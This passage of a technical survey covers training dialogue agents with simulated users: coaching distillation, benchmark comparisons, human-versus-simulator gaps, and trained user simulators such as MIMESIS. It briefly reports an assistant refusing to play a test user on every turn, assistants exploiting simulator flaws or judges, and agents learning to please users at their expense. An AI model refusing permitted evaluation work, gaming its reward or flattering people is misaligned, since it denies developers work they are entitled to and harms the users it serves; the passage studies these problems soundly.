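where $H$ is the public conversation and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weight responds to the difference. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is simply the teacher's probability divided by the sum of both. If the note raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its weight is 0.75. If the note lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1, the weight is 0.25, and an unaffected token has a weight of 0.5. In the hotel example, the question about location would probably get high weights and the long list low ones.

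Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_k \log \pi(y_k \mid H, y_{<k})\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the coaching. The weights are never negative, so the coaching term doesn't directly penalise any token. But because the agent sampled these tokens from its own probabilities, equal weights would cancel out on average. Only the differences between weights have a lasting effect, so tokens with below-average weights should still become less likely.

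The agent doesn't need a note after training, because the note is never part of its input. Even during training, it writes each reply before the note exists. The loss changes the probabilities the agent assigns given only the public conversation, so anything it learns from the coaching has to be stored in its weights. For instance, it may learn to ask about priorities before listing hotels. SWEET-RL's critic also had hidden information, but about the solution rather than the user.

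The method requires an extra call to the coaching model and some rescoring for each coached reply, but no new conversation. It can only adjust the weight of words the agent wrote, so if no rollout includes a question about location, the note can't add one. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model generates the thoughts, so they aren't observations of a person's mind, and the agent may learn to satisfy needs that the simulator tends to make up. When the simulated user in training was the same, agents trained with coaching averaged 31.1 with nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 29.5 for agents trained without it.

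### Four methods on one benchmark

Bao and colleagues compared STAGPO with GRPO, InfoPO and UserRL's scheme on ToolWOZ. The checklist method and coached distillation have no ToolWOZ results and were tested with different models and training data, so their scores can't be ranked against these. All the agents in the next table started from Qwen3.5-2B and were trained with 40% of the simulated users' sentences masked.

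| Method | Cold start | Training runs | Clear users | Masked users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGPO | Yes | 3 | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| STAGPO | No | 1 | 74.8% | 67.1% |
| GRPO | Yes | 3 | 70.5% | 62.5% |
| GRPO | No | 3 | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| InfoPO | No | 1 | 78.3% | 74.0% |
| UserRL's scheme | Yes | 1 | 61.4% | 57.9% |

The cold start helped STAGPO and hurt GRPO. Bao and colleagues suggest that it narrows what the agent tries, and that GRPO then reinforces everything in a successful rollout, including repeated tool calls. The fairest comparison is therefore between STAGPO with the cold start and GRPO without it. With clear users, STAGPO leads by 5.4 points. Its three runs ranged from 81.5% to 86.6% and GRPO's from 76.2% to 82.3%, so the lead is probably real but could be much smaller. With masked users, STAGPO's worst run (75.7%) was just ahead of GRPO's best (75.2%).

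InfoPO's single run falls within GRPO's range, so this test doesn't show that the information reward helped. Kong and colleagues found a clear advantage over UserRL's scheme, as did Bao and colleagues. But a large part of the gap here may come from the cold start, because UserRL's scheme began from the same cold start that lowered GRPO's score. When both training and testing used clear users, UserRL's scheme reached 76.5%, about the same as GRPO from that cold start.

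The ranking of the top methods also depends on which simulated users they train with. With clear users in both training and testing, InfoPO scored 85.3% and STAGPO averaged 82.3%. STAGPO's average comes from two runs that were meant to be identical but scored 88.1% and 76.4%.

The differences mostly disappear with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, trained with masked users and tested with clear ones. STAGPO scored 87.1%, GRPO 85.9% and InfoPO 83.8%, with one run each, while UserRL's scheme reached 69.2%. The 4B model already solved most of the tasks before training, so better credit assignment had less room to help.

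On τ²-bench retail, the 2B STAGPO agent scored 45.8% with clear users, compared with 35.4% for InfoPO and 34.4% for GRPO. But STAGPO's reward there also gave partial credit for correct database changes and deducted points for failed tool calls, so the gap can't be attributed to the turn comparison alone. Ordinary GRPO with gradually increasing masking also reached 45.8%, and the test had only 24 tasks.

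## Simulators trained on human conversations, and tests with other users

Agents often have higher success rates with simulated customers than with real ones. Phan and colleagues, who developed the MIMESIS simulator at Meta, report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people. When frontier models such as Claude Opus 5 played the user, the same agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4%. With two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, its success rate was respectively 16.0 and 14.9 points lower than with real people.

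Such errors also affect training. If every attempt had an 84% chance of success, the agent would succeed on all eight attempts in about a quarter of groups of eight, compared with 3% at its success rate with human users. GRPO learns nothing from a group with no failures. The agent would also get little practice with whatever makes conversations with people fail.

### What 451 people did differently

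*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures the mismatch in more detail. The researchers recruited 451 adults through Prolific, a crowd-work site, to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

Four of their scores compare behaviour: communication style, how users share information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to the agent's errors. Each score averages several features. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

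$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, if people repeated themselves in 10% of messages and a simulator did so in 30%, the score would be 100 × 20/40 = 50. The formula compares whole populations, so a simulator can score well by matching the average person without varying as people do.

A fifth measure, expected calibration error, compares the agent's success with simulated users and with people:

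$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $b$ is one of five levels of task difficulty, $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at that level, and $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. A simulator that raises success by 20 points on the easy tasks and lowers it by 20 on the hard ones gets the overall average exactly right, but its error is 0.20.

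Phan and colleagues report that every simulator trained to play the user came within 10.3 points of the human success rate, closer than any ordinary model. But one of these simulators, Sotopia-7B, had a calibration error of 0.202, within the frontier models' range of 0.188 to 0.208.

The last measure compares ratings of the agent. An overall index averages all six measures on a scale of 0 to 100. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 scored 72.4, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

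The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and adapted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. They also rated the agent too favourably. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale. The results of the database check were only weakly related to how people rated the conversations, so training on that check alone doesn't directly encourage what people valued.

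The participants were also role-playing, not making requests of their own. Some may have forgotten an instruction, as the human customers in Takanobu and colleagues' data did, so the agent may not have caused every failure with people. The human reference scores in Phan and colleagues' paper are identical to those in this study, so the two papers probably use the same conversations and aren't independent evidence.

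### Learning the user's side of a conversation

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argue that a model trained to be a helpful assistant makes a poor user. They trained UserLM-8b on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Developers normally use such data to teach a model the assistant's replies. UserLM-8b learns the person's messages instead, by minimising

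$$-\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log P(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and $z$ is a summary of what the user wanted. The assistant's messages serve only as context, the reverse of the masking in agent training. The final item, $u_{K+1}$, is a special token that ends the conversation, which prompted models seldom do by themselves.

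GPT-4o wrote the summaries, which intentionally omit details. Researchers needed to give the simulator a goal to direct it to a particular task, but if the summary included every detail, the simulator would merely repeat it.

Training worked better from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant. On conversations from another collection, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for a prompted Llama-3-8B. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely ones. UserLM-8b's opening messages also had as varied a vocabulary as real users' messages, while GPT-4o's were more repetitive.

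In coding and maths conversations, a GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. In one example, UserLM-8b expressed the same request less directly and the assistant failed. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. However, a simulator that garbled the task would also lower the success rate, so the drop alone doesn't prove that UserLM-8b is more realistic.

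UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the τ-bench index, below most of the prompted models. It was trained on open-ended chats with brief goals, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers and conditions. Training on human conversations therefore doesn't guarantee a good simulator for every task.

Phan and colleagues explain that a model can imitate how people write but miss the state of mind behind their words. HumanLM, another user model, addresses this weakness by checking the states it generates in training against what real users wrote. If the real reply was "That's not what I asked", a state describing annoyance should score better than one describing satisfaction. On τ-bench, though, a version called HumanLM-opinion had an index of just 46.9.

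### One assistant, several training users

For training, a simulator's style matters less than whether the resulting assistant serves people better. The human tests of UserRL and PPP didn't compare training simulators, and the report on UserLM-R1 leaves it unclear whether people took part. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared them directly. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with the same GRPO recipe and changed only the user, which was always based on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

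- The basic role-player follows the user prompt from CollabLLM.
- The second version starts with a real person's first message and role-plays the rest.
- The third also adopts a manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
- The fine-tuned user learned from the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, as UserLM did, and also starts with a real message.

The simulated user had the same manner in every rollout in a group. Otherwise, a rollout could have received a negative advantage just because its user was impatient. Conversations lasted up to five turns and were scored by two LLM judges that were given the user's goal.

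The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and judges check it against a list of requirements. They also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The next table shows the results, with the simulator scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| User in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with basic role-player | Score with fine-tuned user |
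|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| With real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| With varied manner | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The trained assistants scored almost the same with the basic role-player but differed by almost ten points with the fine-tuned user, so a developer who tested only with the role-player would have missed the difference.

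### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose one. The assistants were the untrained one and those trained with the basic role-player and the fine-tuned user.

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to the untrained assistant in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the assistant trained with the role-player in 57.3%, counting ties as half. They preferred the role-player's assistant to the untrained one in only 50.6%, well within the margin of error of an even split. One participant found a reply from the fine-tuned user's assistant "more personal and natural", but others found its replies too long when they wanted something brief.

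These are preferences between individual replies, not measures of the finished text. The conversation continued from whichever reply the participant chose, so each assistant had to build on the other's replies. The test therefore provides little evidence about strategies that take several turns to work.

The null result for the role-player seems to conflict with CollabLLM's own study, in which people preferred the trained assistant, but the two projects used different models and rewards. CollabLLM's participants also had nearly the same instructions as its simulated user, which may have reduced the mismatch between training and testing.

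### Why a larger role-player did not help

Suh and colleagues next tried larger simulators, testing the assistants only on WildBench. With the third kind of role-player, the share of requirements met was 57.7% using Qwen2.5-14B, 57.5% using the newer Qwen3-14B, and 59.2% using Qwen3-32B. They attribute these results to stronger models writing more fluently but not more like a typical user, though they didn't test this separately.

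Their claim of no significant benefit is slightly too strong, because the assistant trained with the 32B role-player beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Still, size helped more with fine-tuned users. Assistants trained with the 7B, 14B and 32B fine-tuned users met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements. The larger fine-tuned users also predicted real users' messages better, which somewhat supports the idea that larger models help when they are trained to imitate people.

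Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having the same judges score its single replies to real conversation histories. It met 61.0% of requirements, more than any assistant trained with a role-player and about the same as the one trained with the 14B fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to fixed histories. In live conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Training with a poor simulator can therefore give worse results than training without one, and even a good simulator added little here.

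The benefits were greatest in creative writing and role-play. In maths and coding, the choice between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned user made no significant difference, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person. None of the assistants used tools, so the study doesn't show how a fine-tuned user would affect a customer-service agent.

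### How well other simulators predicted the human result

The tests with unfamiliar simulators correctly favoured the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. They also suggested that its advantage grows during a conversation. Both assistants' scores fell in later turns when they talked to the fine-tuned user, but the scores of the assistant trained with the second role-player fell faster.

In the same tests, the basic role-player's assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with the fine-tuned user, but people had no clear preference between the two assistants. The judges in these tests had also provided the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what they scored highly. WildBench, which used three other judges, came closer to the human result, with a win rate of 55.4%.

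Testing an agent with a different user can show that it has adapted to one simulator, but not whether it has adapted to its judges. Only three assistants have been tested with people so far, too few to tell how reliably such tests predict human preferences.

### Three stages of training for MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues applied trained user simulators to agents that use tools. They built 4B and 9B versions of MIMESIS in three stages.

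In the first, the model was trained on 21.2 million examples to predict people's next messages. This taught it to write like a user but suppressed its reasoning. In a similar run, a 9B model wrote far less before answering, and its accuracy on a test of predicting students' mistakes fell from 60.7% to 25.7%.

The second stage used 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the replies. MIMESIS learned to write a private thought before its public message. The finished 9B model reasoned at length again and scored 63.0% on the test.

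The third stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. One of them taught the simulator to display 13 difficult behaviours in customer-support conversations. Five concern the user's demands:

- judging an answer by a standard they never stated
- adding requirements after the agent has made progress
- imposing restrictions that rule out the agent's solution
- packing too many requests into one message
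- contradicting an earlier statement

Three of the eight user behaviors concern information: declining to answer a clarifying question, blaming the agent for not guessing what the user left out, and relying on a false claim. The other five are insisting on something impossible, suddenly changing the subject, abandoning an unfinished request, complaining impatiently without saying what is wrong, and belittling the agent.

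GPT-5.6 identified these behaviours in ThoughtTrace, starting from a list of 16 categories. It could propose new ones but did so in only four of 862 annotations, so the 13 behaviours largely reflect what the developers expected to find.

The reward for this task is

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where $e$ measures whether the behaviour appears, $p$ whether it comes at a suitable moment, $n$ how natural the conversation is, and $c$ whether it fits the scenario's facts and rules. The program halves the reward if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out, as in "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". A third of the examples require no difficult behaviour. But because $c$ has so little weight, a user who ignores the facts of the scenario can still earn 0.9.

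MIMESIS-9B had the lowest calibration error of the simulators tested, at 0.069, but on another benchmark a judge could still distinguish its conversations from human ones 88.7% of the time. It can also exaggerate a customer's traits. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants the cheapest desk lamp. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then provided them. GPT-5.5 gave them immediately. MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer, so an agent that followed the shop's rules couldn't complete the exchange.

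### Agents trained with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B agents in UserRL's environments, one with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and the other with MIMESIS-9B. A third agent trained with MIMESIS-9B and also received coaching based on the simulator's private thoughts. They tested all three agents with nine other simulated users: five frontier models and four released simulators. The next table shows scores averaged over these nine users, both overall and for four of the eight environments. Scores are on UserRL's scale multiplied by 100, so they can exceed 100 in IntentionGym.

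| Environment | Untrained | GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 18.49 | 26.10 | 29.54 | 31.09 |
| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| TauGym | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| IntentionGym | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |

With each of the nine test users, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher overall than the one trained with GPT-5.5, and coaching raised the score further. But the nine tests appear to reuse the same trained agents rather than repeat the training, so an agent from a lucky training run would score better with all nine users.

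The results for individual environments make the simulator's effect less clear. About a third of the improvement from GPT-5.5 to MIMESIS comes from FunctionGym, and UserRL's version of that environment doesn't use a language model to play the user. MIMESIS might have helped there indirectly, through the agent's practice in other environments, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the difference.

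Another third comes from IntentionGym. This is better evidence for MIMESIS, because the agents hadn't trained there and the task depends on asking good questions. Training with GPT-5.5 lowered the score below the untrained model's. In TauGym, the choice of simulator made little difference.

Coaching's entire net gain comes from TravelGym, which has almost half the weight in the overall average. The agents were also weak compared with UserRL's best 8B agent, which averaged 56.5 on this scale with GPT-4o as the user. Phan and colleagues trained for only 100 steps, apparently without a cold start, so their results may not hold for more thoroughly trained agents.

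None of these agents was tested with human users. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that simulators from different companies may share biases.

### Models judging models

The evaluation of MIMESIS relies on some of the models that helped create it. GPT-5.5 judged the simulator's behaviour during training. It also served as assistant and judge, where needed, on SOUL, a benchmark that covers the same 23 tasks as the rest of the reinforcement learning. MIMESIS-9B leads Claude Opus 5 on SOUL by 65.7 to 64.9. GPT-5.6 compiled the list of difficult behaviours, helped judge the realism of single replies, and played one of the nine test users.

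A preference shared by these models could influence several stages at once, though this doesn't make the results wrong. The τ-bench comparison is less vulnerable because it uses word lists, message patterns and success rates from human conversations. Without the survey ratings, MIMESIS-9B scored 80.2 on that index and GPT-5.5 scored 76.7. Osim-8B, an existing simulator, scored 80.4, so MIMESIS-9B's advantage over other trained simulators disappears.

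A test user can also fail regardless of what the agent does. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in PersuadeGym on all 672 turns, so every agent scored zero there. Occasional refusals would be harder to notice and could distort the comparison.

### Learning from live users

An agent can instead learn from the people it serves, as in OpenClaw-RL (2026), which Li and colleagues include in their survey. Developers then don't need to simulate a person, and the users' needs, hesitations and mistakes are real.

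Live users also keep responding realistically as the assistant changes during training, which even fine-tuned simulators may not do. Suh and colleagues point out that a changing assistant leads conversations into situations missing from the simulator's data. The simulator may respond unrealistically there, and the assistant can learn to exploit those responses.

With real customers, however, the reward is harder to obtain because no program can check whether a customer's goal was met. Su and colleagues' learned reward for live telephone calls missed almost half of the failures. Plain GRPO is also impractical with real customers because it needs repeated attempts at the same task. One of Suh and colleagues' training runs used about 100,000 conversations, which only a popular product could collect quickly.

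When an agent learns from real users, its mistakes also affect people, so it has to be reasonably competent before it starts learning. In simulation, a bad refund costs nothing. Developers would need permission to train on private conversations, and malicious users might try to teach the agent harmful habits.

The greater danger may be an agent that learns to please people at their expense, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations and the 2025 ChatGPT update. If it learned this from live users, it would harm the same people who rewarded it.

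Suh and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Developers could occasionally release the assistant to people, retrain the simulator on the new conversations, and return to simulation. They could also start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only the next few turns, so the simulator's errors have less time to accumulate. But an assistant that practises only one or two turns ahead may never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes later.
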